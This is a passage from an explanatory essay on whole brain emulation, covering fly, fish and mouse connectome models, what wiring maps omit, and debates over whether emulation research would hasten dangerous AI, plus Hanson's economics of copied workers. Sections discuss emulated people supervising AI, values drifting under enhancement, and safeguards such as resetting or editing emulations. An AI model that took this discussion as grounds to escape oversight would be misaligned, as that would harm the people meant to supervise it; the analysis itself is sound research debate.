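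With so little tuning, the model's success depends on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that Ir94e taste neurons, which researchers had linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding. When the team activated these neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar.

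They report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The largest group came from a test of 106 types of neuron. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make the fly extend its proboscis:

| | Real flies extended it | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model also found 10 of the 14 types that do affect it, which is more impressive. Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy without this test, which is a fairer figure.

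The predictions concern two circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, so neither percentage measures how much of a fly the model reproduces. Most predictions are about whether a neuron responds or matters, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

Some of the model's wrong predictions are easy to trace to biology it leaves out. In living flies, a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by silencing another neuron that holds the feeding circuit back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there is nothing for Phantom to silence. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea used neuropeptides. When they blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. The model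 can't reproduce this effect because it contains only synapses.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using wiring from partial maps. They found the 734 missing values, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and how strongly one type affects another, by training the network to detect movement in film clips. They did not fit it to any recordings of neurons, yet many of its cells came to respond as they do in real flies. For example, cells that prefer movement in one direction in flies also did so in the model.

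This result suggests that knowing what a circuit does can replace some measurements, which is encouraging for anyone who can't record from every neuron. But relying on that knowledge weakens one attraction of emulation, which is that nobody has to understand the brain to copy it. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but nobody could write down an equally clear task for most of the human cortex.

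### What drives Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), by Eon's engineers, explains how the fly works and is much more cautious than the publicity.

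They joined several existing pieces of research together. Shiu's model supplies most of the brain, and Lappalainen's supplies the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. The connectome's share of the work varies with the behaviour:

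| Behaviour | What the connectome model does | What the engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Carries signals from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that command grooming | Virtual dust that activates the touch neurons, and a controller that moves the legs |
| Walking | Activates a neuron linked to forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate the way real flies walk |
| Steering | Activates two types of neuron linked to turning | A hand-chosen rule that converts their activity into a turn |
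| Feeding | Carries signals from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | A link from MN9 to the feeding movement |
| Seeing | Receives activity from the separate visual model | Nothing that much affects behaviour yet |

The connectome helps determine when the virtual fly grooms, turns or eats, but not how it moves its legs. Eon's engineers compare their approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, but the virtual fly relies on a handful. The engineers call the visual input "decorative" and warn that the virtual fly doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

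The video therefore adds little evidence about emulation beyond Shiu's original study, which had already covered feeding and grooming without a body. A simple test would be to shuffle the wiring, leave the trained controllers unchanged and see whether the fly still finds its food, but the engineers' account doesn't include one. A virtual fly also probably doesn't need a fly's brain to walk. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to control a different virtual fly, which could walk, make rapid turns in flight and steer through winding trenches.

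### The nerve cord, and a fly that plays Doom

Much of what Eon's engineers had to add happens in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which their brain model lacks. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord that also shows which parts of the body the neurons serve. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. The brain's influence on these local loops looks surprisingly weak. But the researchers calculated influence from the wiring and still have to test it in living flies.

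*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, more neurons than any earlier complete map. Researchers can now trace the wiring from the eyes and antennae to the neurons that move the legs and wings, and compare a male's wiring with a female's. To emulate the fly, they still have to supply models of how its neurons behave.

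Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how Alex Wormuth used it to play Doom, a 1993 shooting game. He fed each frame of the game into the model's sensory neurons and chose which neural activity triggered which movement. When the player took damage, the program sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment. Jessica Paquette connected the fly to Super Mario 64, where it hopped around and ran into walls.

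These games show very little about flies, though Leong takes them as a sign that the map is useful in the real world. No fly has neurons for Doom's controls, so the programmers had to invent the links into and out of the network. Almost any large network will turn changing pictures into changing activity, and a random one might play just as well. The punishment could teach the simulated fly something only if the program also had a rule for changing synapses, and Leong doesn't describe one.

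### Recording and mapping the same fish

The young zebrafish may be a better test of emulation than the fly. It has a backbone and about 100,000 neurons, and it is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain while it is alive. For the ZAPBench dataset, they recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the structure of one fish's brain. Anyone modelling that fish won't have to combine one animal's wiring with another's behaviour.

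The recordings capture about one image a second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes, and people are still correcting the map. Most fish models cover only part of the brain. Immer and colleagues trained one on the ZAPBench recordings to predict activity across almost the whole brain, but it doesn't use the wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues modeled a single circuit, using the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one fish's brainstem to predict how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish.

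### The mouse, from a grain of cortex to a supercomputer

Nobody can record a whole mouse brain this way, because light scatters before it reaches the deeper parts. The US government-funded MICrONS project instead chose a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over almost 19 hours, then scanned the tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons. The map is excellent for studying how structure relates to function, but most of the axons connecting this piece to the rest of the brain are cut off at its edges.

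Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings of this kind, taken from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data, and its core could be reused for new mice. That might be very useful to neuroscientists, but the network does not model the brain's wiring, so it is another simulation rather than an emulation.

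The largest detailed model of a mouse brain covers the whole cortex. The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. SciTechDaily reports that it has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and that it represents the branches of individual neurons. Fugaku reportedly needed about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity.

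The cortex holds only about a seventh of a mouse's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum. No synapse-by-synapse map of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team used databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions. The resulting model is a plausible mouse cortex but doesn't copy that of any individual mouse. SciTechDaily claims that it behaves like a real brain but gives no measurements to support this. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and co-wrote the 2025 survey, calls it "a technical milestone", which seems fair.

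Billeh's earlier model of mouse visual cortex shows why the measurements matter. It had been tuned to fire like real cortex, but in 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that it didn't match recordings of where electrical current enters and leaves the tissue. To fix this, they had to change the connection strengths and add signals from other parts of the cortex.

### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

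The best-known brain simulation projects promised far more than this. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he told a TED audience that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union then chose the Human Brain Project, which he helped design, as one of its largest research programmes. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million.

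Neither project simulated a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and Markram soon lost control of the project. Its new leaders moved it towards shared tools, and it left other researchers detailed brain atlases, neuromorphic computers and a digital platform called EBRAINS.

Blue Brain kept to its plan of building rat cortex in detail. One of its last large models had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, grew branches for them and put synapses where the branches passed close together. They then removed synapses until the numbers matched those in real tissue. The model's spontaneous activity and its response to a simulated touch on the whiskers both resembled a living rat's.

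But two neurons that touch don't always form a synapse, and a real brain may choose its connections by rules that the builders didn't know. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project for settling for wiring that was only statistically realistic. Blue Brain modelled individual neurons in enormous detail before anyone had an accurate map of how they connect. Shiu's fly model, which has the map but hardly any detail, produced more predictions testable in a living animal. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since no complete map of a rat's cortex existed, but it suggests that accurate wiring matters more than elaborate neurons at this stage.

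### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Accurate wiring still isn't enough, as Usnea and the worm's stray signals show. A connectome made with an electron microscope contains very little information about the brain's molecules. A transmitter's effect at a synapse depends on the receptors there, so glutamate excites some cells and inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory everywhere in the fly because the images don't show the receptors. The images also often miss gap junctions.

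Neuromodulators change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a fly that has just eaten, although the connectome is the same in both. Worms have over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and researchers have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs so far. Researchers can track only a few of these chemicals in a living mouse brain.

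Glial cells, which support neurons, are missing from the models too. They absorb transmitters and regulate the energy supply, and in mice some change their activity along with neurons when the animal recalls a frightening event. Most models also lack a proper body. Hormones, hunger and the feeling of a leg touching the ground all affect what the brain does next.

Plasticity, the ability of neural connections to change with experience, is the most damaging omission for anyone who wants an intelligent copy. Suppose someone stimulates the sugar-sensing neurons in Shiu's virtual brain a thousand times. When the stimulation stops, the inputs fade within milliseconds, the voltages return to rest, and the model is back in its starting state in about a fifth of a second, unless a loop of neurons keeps itself active. The next stimulation will have the same effect as the first, because nothing in the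 model has changed.

Fixed connections still allow some kinds of memory. A language model's connections stay fixed during a conversation, but it can use what someone told it a minute ago because the program keeps the text. A brain can likewise hold a telephone number briefly through ongoing neural activity, but its lasting memories depend on changes in synapses. A human emulation with fixed synapses might therefore remember its childhood but not that morning. It also couldn't learn a new skill, which even people with severe amnesia can often do.

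To give a model plasticity, researchers need a rule for changing each synapse. One common rule depends on the order of the spikes. If the receiving neuron spikes t milliseconds after the sending one, the synapse's strength w changes by:

Δw = A · e^(−t/τ)

If the receiving neuron spikes first, the synapse weakens by a similar formula. A and τ differ between types of synapse, and neuromodulators can change them or reverse the effect. A scan of a dead brain shows how large a synapse had become, but not the rule that made it grow. Researchers can sometimes work out the rule from other evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe a study in which scientists combined a map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its own sensory signals. Doing the same for every kind of synapse in a human brain would be a huge task.

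How much detail an emulation needs depends on what it has to do. Wiring, transmitter types and very simple neuron models are enough to predict a good deal about a reflex that is over in a second, but not enough for hunger, moods or lasting memories. No existing model shows how much more detail those require.

### What a perfect fly would be worth to AI

Even a perfect emulation of a fly could do only what a fly can do, such as fly through a cluttered room, find rotting fruit and learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. It would do this with about 140,000 neurons, which might interest people who build small drones. *OpenWorm* cites AI researchers who think that feedback between senses and movement could help AI learn from less data. *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that the worm's compact circuits could guide the design of small, robust networks for robot navigation.

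These are modest benefits, and engineers might get them more easily by training a network directly, as Vaxenburg and colleagues did. Enlarging a fly's brain wouldn't make it capable of mathematics, because a fly's genome and environment produce a brain suited to a fly's life. Engineers could copy that brain perfectly and still not know how to build a different one.

An emulation would be more valuable as something to experiment on. Researchers could stop it, save it, change one synapse and run the same minute again, which they can't do with a living animal. If it included plasticity, they could watch every synapse as the emulation learned. In a mouse emulation, that might reveal the cortical learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks brain-like AI needs. Animal emulations might therefore contribute to AI mainly by giving researchers an understanding of the brain that they can apply to brain-inspired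 AI.

Zanichelli and colleagues think a working mouse emulation would also probably trigger massive investment in human emulation. A fly emulation wouldn't have the same effect, but it could show researchers how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which they would have to do for a human brain.

### Tests that would show which details matter

Researchers now choose their own tests, which makes it hard to compare an emulation of a crawling worm with one of a feeding fly. Eon's engineers are drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Any standard should include tests that a well-tuned imitation would probably fail.

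A model with the wrong settings can still predict ordinary activity, so a harder test is whether it predicts the effects of switching single neurons on or off. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly's brain would take about 20 billion measurements. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues propose using the connectome to choose which pairs to test. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, which leaves about 2 million to test.

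This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often false in the worm. Researchers could check the assumption in the fly by also testing a random sample of pairs of neurons that share no synapse. If those neurons rarely affected each other, the case for copying brains from their wiring would be much stronger. If they often did, a human emulation would also need a map of chemical signals, and the scan would have to record far more molecules.

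Researchers could test which details matter by building several emulations of the same animal's brain. One would have only synapses, another would add gap junctions, and others would add neuropeptides or plasticity. They would fit every version to the same recordings, then compare how well each predicted experiments held out of the fitting. If adding gap junctions never improved a prediction, an emulation could probably leave them out. Testing a version with shuffled wiring would show how much of the accuracy came from the connectome, and comparing the animal with a second living one would show how close a match anyone could reasonably expect.

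The tests also have to last long enough to involve learning. Researchers could expose the virtual fly to a smell while shocking it, then check whether it avoids the smell the next day and whether it forgets at the same rate as a real fly.

The most revealing test for anyone who hopes to copy a particular person would be whether emulations can reproduce the differences between individual flies. Even genetically identical flies have different habits that persist for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. A team could measure the habits of a hundred flies, scan their brains and build an emulation from each scan without knowing which fly it came from. If the emulations of the left-turning flies also turned left, the scans would have captured something about those individuals that a generic fly model lacks.

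## Whether brain research would produce dangerous AI before a useful emulation

Investing in emulation during a halt makes sense only if emulated people would make powerful AI safer when it came. Many people who worry about AI have thought they would. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Anna Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer start to general AI. Critics reply that the research would give AI developers dangerous techniques long before it produced an emulated person anyone could trust.

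### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a hopeful argument that she had developed with Carl Shulman. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A powerful AI will rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most large rearrangements would kill us. Possible goals vary far more than human ones do, so it is hard to design an AI that would keep us alive.
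2. An emulation copies a particular person, so it starts with human goals. People know roughly what to expect from a human and can prepare safeguards in advance.
3. On fast computers, emulated researchers could do many years of work in one calendar year. A developer ahead of its rivals could then afford to be careful.
4. The emulated researchers could use that time to work out how to build AI safely.

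Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If a developer with the same lead could run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Computers would also seem to them to improve more slowly, which would make it easier to keep up with the AI programs they were testing.

The argument depends heavily on that speed. At five times human speed, the 2026 memo's upper estimate for present hardware, a four-year lead gives emulated researchers 20 years to work. That would still help, but a larger team of ordinary researchers might get as much done.

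Salamon accepted that emulation could not be a stable end state. Emulated researchers could design general AI faster than we can, so the world would soon have general AI unless research stopped. Experimenters might also change the emulations by trial and error, and competition might then favour job skills over the values that usually accompany those skills. She claimed only that emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

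She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them also speeds up brain-like AI. At a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected their opinions.

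The 2009 and 2011 groups didn't necessarily disagree. Emulation could be the safer way to reach general AI, but working on it could still be a mistake if brain-like AI would probably arrive first.

### The parts come before the whole

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this worry into a general argument. Its author would welcome a finished emulation, who might make herself more intelligent and then protect humanity from dangerous AI. The objection is to what researchers would have to discover along the way:

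1. A human emulation has many components, including models of how neurons signal and how they change over hours or days. Some are much harder to get than others, so researchers will have many of them long before they have all of them.
2. Some of these components help to make human brains powerful. A partial emulation that contains them could be dangerous even if it can't speak and doesn't resemble a person.
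3. AI developers are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn such components into more capable AI.
4. The main benefit, a trustworthy human mind in a computer, comes only when nearly everything works.

The essay therefore treats a project as harmful while it has solved between 5% and 95% of the problem, and predicts that most projects that make progress will end up in that range. It uses "partial emulation" very broadly, to include an accurate long-term model of one neuron and even the methods for making such a model.

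The author gives a more concrete example in the comments. Suppose a laboratory emulates a mouse as practice for emulating a human. The emulated mouse is harmless, but another group could enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result as AI companies train their models. If that worked, the group would have a powerful AI without the human values that were supposed to make emulation safe.

One commenter objected that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The author answered that people want an emulation because it could do something AI can't. If so, a laboratory that completes an emulation will have put that ability into a computer, and will probably have had much of it working before the emulation was complete.

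This answer leaves out another reason to want an emulation. People might trust a copied person more than an equally capable AI, in which case she could supervise the AI even if she could do nothing it couldn't. The answer is therefore a stronger argument against expecting an emulated person to outthink AI than against expecting her to oversee it reliably.

A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, but that would be hard if it lasted decades and needed over a thousand people just to prepare tissue. It could also try to copy every detail of the brain without understanding any of them. The essay calls this unworkable, and Byrnes agrees in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He says that even the fastest computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors, so engineers have to know which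 details they can skip.

A project could instead leave out plasticity, and so reveal little about how brains learn. But the author thinks an emulated person who stays accurate for about a minute would be no more useful than a modern language model. This is a serious problem for Salamon's hope, because the ability to learn both makes an emulation useful and makes its components worth taking.

The argument also complicates the case for emulation during a halt. If governments stopped AI development but exempted emulation, brain researchers might discover the algorithms that the halt was meant to keep out of use. The exemption would therefore need to limit what they could study or publish.

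### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Anyone emulating a human brain will have to infer much of what recordings and scans leave out. Some people hope to fill these gaps by training the emulation until it behaves correctly.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this training would make the emulation more capable without necessarily making it more human. For instance, suppose a scan doesn't show how a certain kind of synapse changes with experience. Engineers could insert an adjustable rule and train it until the emulation remembers a list of words as well as the original person did. Many rules might pass that test, but most would differ from the one the person's brain used, and they might change the emulation's habits or loyalties in ways that the person's own would never have changed.

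The essay imagines an emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes less like one as the substituted rules alter it. Meanwhile, its builders would have shown AI companies how to combine parts of a brain with machine learning.

The best evidence on the other side is Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system, in which training on a suitable task recovered some of the biology. But that model's connections stayed fixed after training, and nobody has shown that training can recover the rules by which a brain changes over months.

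### What a wiring map would reveal

Byrnes agrees that a project to build a full human emulation would probably produce dangerous AI techniques first. But in the comments on the essay, he defends connectomics (the making of connectomes) and says some such projects are among those he is most enthusiastic about.

Byrnes argues that a connectome is a snapshot of what a brain has learned and contains little about how it learned. It is like a file of a trained AI model's parameters without the program that trained it. He considers the cortex's learning algorithm the dangerous part. Anyone looking for that algorithm already has the MICrONS map and tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a map of the whole brain would add little.

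A connectome would add much more to our knowledge of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks the innate drives behind human kindness originate. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that specialists carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first.

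AI developers could use the results to give a brain-like AI something like compassion. They don't need those results to make it intelligent, so they have little reason to do the work themselves. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, from the Washington think tank IFP, makes a similar case. Existing maps omit the deep brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and mapping these might help developers design better rewards for AI.

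The order of discovery would also matter for emulation. Byrnes expects that if researchers understood the cortex first, any emulations they made would have the wrong innate drives. They might be as clever as the original people but lack what made those people safe. If a complete human connectome already existed when somebody worked out the learning algorithm, emulation might come soon after brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks that with good secrecy and luck, emulation could even have a few years without competition.

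The essay gives this argument only slight support. Publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and research that stays away from the core of intelligence may be too limited to make AI safe. The essay compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot who know there is probably a good car but can't tell which. Byrnes thinks funders should examine each proposal instead of rejecting the whole category.

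They also disagree about how soon general AI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and so would rather protect a long delay than give up some of it for research that may not help. Byrnes thinks the chance of it taking that long is less than even, and doubts that any pause could stop basic research everywhere.

Byrnes is probably right that a map reveals much more about what a brain has learned than about how it learns. But in a study of the elephantnose fish, a partial map helped to explain one form of learning once scientists combined it with other data. The risk from a connectome will therefore depend on what other data researchers collect with it.

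### How much faster would AI arrive?

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that the emulation researcher Randal Koene opened by asking whether brain research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. Later at the event, Koene and Sandberg discussed this and concluded that it wouldn't necessarily. Wiley explains that emulation depends more on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons than on understanding the algorithms they carry out.

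That is a reason to doubt that a breakthrough is inevitable, but it doesn't show that one is unlikely. In another interview, Koene seemed to expect scientists to understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate it. Schons, who wants emulation to succeed, also hopes it will help people find computational methods in nature and use them elsewhere.

The 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, tries to put a number on the risk. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the size of a $100 million investment relative to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

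speed-up = 3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days, depending on how generous the assumptions are. The 3% reflects how little neuroscience seems to have contributed to recent AI. The memo cites Samuel Gershman's argument that ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman (2026) likewise expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in brain mapping.

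An average is a poor guide to a danger that might come from one discovery. If the discovery would bring general AI forward by five years, an expected speed-up of 0.8 days implies about a 1 in 2,300 chance that the $100 million would produce it. That chance may be reasonable for a grant to build microscopes, but it seems low for a project that aims to find out how the cortex learns. The memo's high estimate allows for a 20% chance per decade of such a breakthrough somewhere in neuroscience, but still assigns the investment only a share based on its size.

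The figure is also for far less funding than a human emulation would need. For $10 billion, the same calculation gives about 80 days, or 400 days on the most generous assumptions. Even 80 days could matter to people who were close to making AI safe. The low estimate is a good reply to objections to a small grant, but it does little to answer arguments about what happens when emulation is nearly complete.

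### Whether a copied person would stay trustworthy

Salamon's hope and the partial-emulation argument both assume that a finished human emulation would be reasonably safe. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, disputes this. It argues that someone can have human desires without caring much about anyone else's, as Joseph Stalin did, and that people wouldn't need locks or police if everyone shared the same interests. It also argues that an AI that deserved absolute power would want nothing for itself, and that no human meets this standard.

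The essay concludes that emulated people who could greatly enhance themselves would need supervision by an even more capable AI that was already safe. If that is right, nobody could rely on them to create the first safe AI.

This standard may be too strict, since Salamon claimed only that humans are relatively familiar. A decent person might be a better choice than an AI whose goals nobody understood. But our experience is of people who have bodies, equals and limits on their power, and an emulated person might have none of these.

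An emulated person's mind might change even if nobody intended it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that antidepressants affect how people process emotion, and that changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. Deliberately making her more intelligent would be a far larger change. She would also have to use her changed mind to judge whether she was still herself.

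Competition could make this worse. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Developers who refused that trade could fall behind those who accepted it.

Isolation would remove some of the ordinary pressure to behave well. If an emulated person ran at 1,000 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a friend's answer would feel to her like nearly 17 hours. Most of her conversations might be with copies of herself, who would share her blind spots. At five times human speed, isolation would be a much smaller problem, but she would also have much less extra time to work on AI safety.

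Great power would test her in a way her earlier life probably hadn't. Very few autocrats have served their citizens well, though *3. Uploading* notes that people who become autocrats may not be typical. A project could choose someone with an excellent reputation, but she would have earned it while others could still dismiss or arrest her, so it would be limited evidence of how she would act once they couldn't.

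Engineers could use safeguards on emulations that are impossible with ordinary people. Salamon suggested testing an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state and giving it a narrow role, but acknowledged that people might object on moral grounds. A commenter on *3. Uploading* proposed monitoring and editing an emulated person's brain, and called the idea dystopian. Restoring her to the same state every morning would limit how far her values could drift, but she would forget each day's work. Her 4,000 years would become about 1.5 million separate days, connected only by notes. The people who restored or edited her would also have to be trustworthy.

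Being copied from a human is therefore some reason to trust an emulation, mainly at first and while other people can still overrule it. It is a much weaker reason once engineers have enhanced the emulation, cut it off from its peers and put it beyond anyone's control.

### Observations that would change the answer

Flourish's search for the cortex's learning algorithm may provide the earliest evidence on whether brain research helps AI. If its models learned more than conventional ones from the same data and computing power, it would look much more reasonable to fear that AI developers will use discoveries about the brain. The essay accepts that emulation research would then add less danger, because the critical discovery would already have been made. If Flourish found nothing useful after several years, the memo's low estimate would become more credible.

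It would also help to know how often wiring maps lead researchers to rules of learning. Several more results like the one from the elephantnose fish, especially in the mammalian cortex, would weaken Byrnes's case for treating connectomics as safe. His case would be stronger if better maps explained innate drives but added little about learning.

Researchers could use flies to test the claim about machine learning. They could build one fly emulation with measured plasticity rules and another with rules trained to produce the same short-term behaviour. If both continued to match living flies for weeks, filling gaps with trained rules would look safer. If only the emulation with measured rules did, a human emulation built with trained rules probably wouldn't remain the same person for long.

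Testing whether values survive would require an animal with a richer social life. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, scientists don't agree on what would make an emulation good enough. For mice, one sensible requirement would be that an emulated mother still retrieves pups that stray from the nest, months after the scan and after engineers have enlarged her cortex. Failure would be a strong warning against enhancing a copied human, but success would be less informative, because caring for pups doesn't show what a copied human would do with power over everyone else. The test would also require an emulated mouse that can learn, the kind of partial emulation that critics fear AI developers would use.

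## Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied workers

An emulated person who could learn could hold a job, and her employer could copy her instead of recruiting anyone else. Hanson has studied how this would change the economy since *If Uploads Come First* in 1994. His fullest account is the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which assumes that cheap emulation arrives well before human-level AI and uses standard economics to predict what would follow. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he expects the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of the situations that could arise if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall.

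### From one lawyer to a whole profession

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of an emulated contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend her the price of a new computer brain and body for a copy of herself. The copy would start with a debt and no possessions, but with all of her legal training. If a lawyer's earnings would cover the repayments and still leave the copy a life worth living, she might well agree. Investors can then repeat the offer, and each new copy competes with the others for clients. Earnings fall until she no longer thinks another copy's life would be worth living.

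Most emulated lawyers could refuse and the result would hardly change, because one willing lawyer can fill the profession. The full argument has five steps, each with its own assumptions:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Copying a trained worker costs little more than the hardware she runs on | Emulation works, the law allows copying, and factories can keep making the hardware |
| Employers and lenders copy the most productive people who are willing | A few very able people agree, and lenders expect repayment |
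| Copies enter each trade until the wage is close to the cost of running one | Clans compete instead of limiting their numbers, and no government enforces a higher wage |
| Most human labour loses its market value | Copies can do nearly every job, and few customers insist on a human |
| Owners of capital gain | The copies, and whoever governs them, respect existing property |

The forecast depends most on competition and weak regulation. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said he assumes little regulation because that case is easier to analyse. He also thinks cautious countries would lose out to a few permissive ones, and employers would evade a minimum wage by running hidden copies. In the book, Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent this outcome, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

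Surveillance might be easier than Hanson suggests as long as emulations are expensive. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips, the central figure in the 2026 memo, would be hard to hide. That figure also makes the hardware assumption look demanding, since a million copies would need 20 billion chips. If factories couldn't keep up, employers would bid up the rent on existing chips. Wages would then stay high, and the chips' owners would make much of the profit.

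### When a copy would undercut a professional

Hanson's account of the wage in the io9 interview amounts to a short formula:

w = c + T/n + m

Here w is the hourly wage, c is the cost of running a copy for an hour, and T is the cost of training the original. Hanson divides T by the number of trained copies, but here n is the total number of hours they work, which gives an hourly figure. The last term, m, is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

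Suppose that running a copy costs $40,000 an hour at human speed, as in the memo's central case, and that a human professional earns $200. The cost has to fall 200-fold before copies can compete. Since 2⁷·⁶ is about 200, that takes about 7.6 halvings. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for ordinary computers, the cost halves every 1.9 years. The table ignores training and the extra payment m, and holds the human wage at $200 until copies arrive:

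| Halvings | Years | Cost of a copy per hour | Wage in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $40,000 | $200 |
| 7 | 13 | $313 | $200 |
| 8 | 15 | $156 | $156 |
| 9 | 17 | $78 | $78 |
| 10 | 19 | $39 | $39 |
| 12 | 23 | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| 15 | 29 | $1.22 | $1.22 |

For more than fourteen years, the falling cost does not affect the professional. Once the cost has halved eight times, a copy costs $156 an hour and can earn $200, a profit of $44. Lenders finance more copies until the wage falls to $156 and the profit disappears. After that, the wage halves whenever the cost does. The professional can work for $156 an hour, and perhaps $78, but few people could live on what the trade pays a decade later.

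Training hardly affects this if there are enough copies. If the original trains for 2,000 hours at $156 an hour, the training costs about $312,000. A single copy working 2,000 hours would have to earn an extra $156 an hour to pay for it, but with a thousand copies, each would have to earn only an extra 16 cents an hour.

Sleep is more expensive, because a copy who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three hours of computing for every hour of work. The cost would then have to fall 600-fold, which would take about three more years. Hanson would instead copy a rested worker each morning and end or retire the copy when its task is done. He expects these short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. He thinks wages would stay above the cost of hardware, but within roughly a factor of four of it once a thousand people's scans are competing for jobs. A copy that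 costs $9.80 to run might therefore earn up to about $39.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already put the argument into a formal model of growth:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

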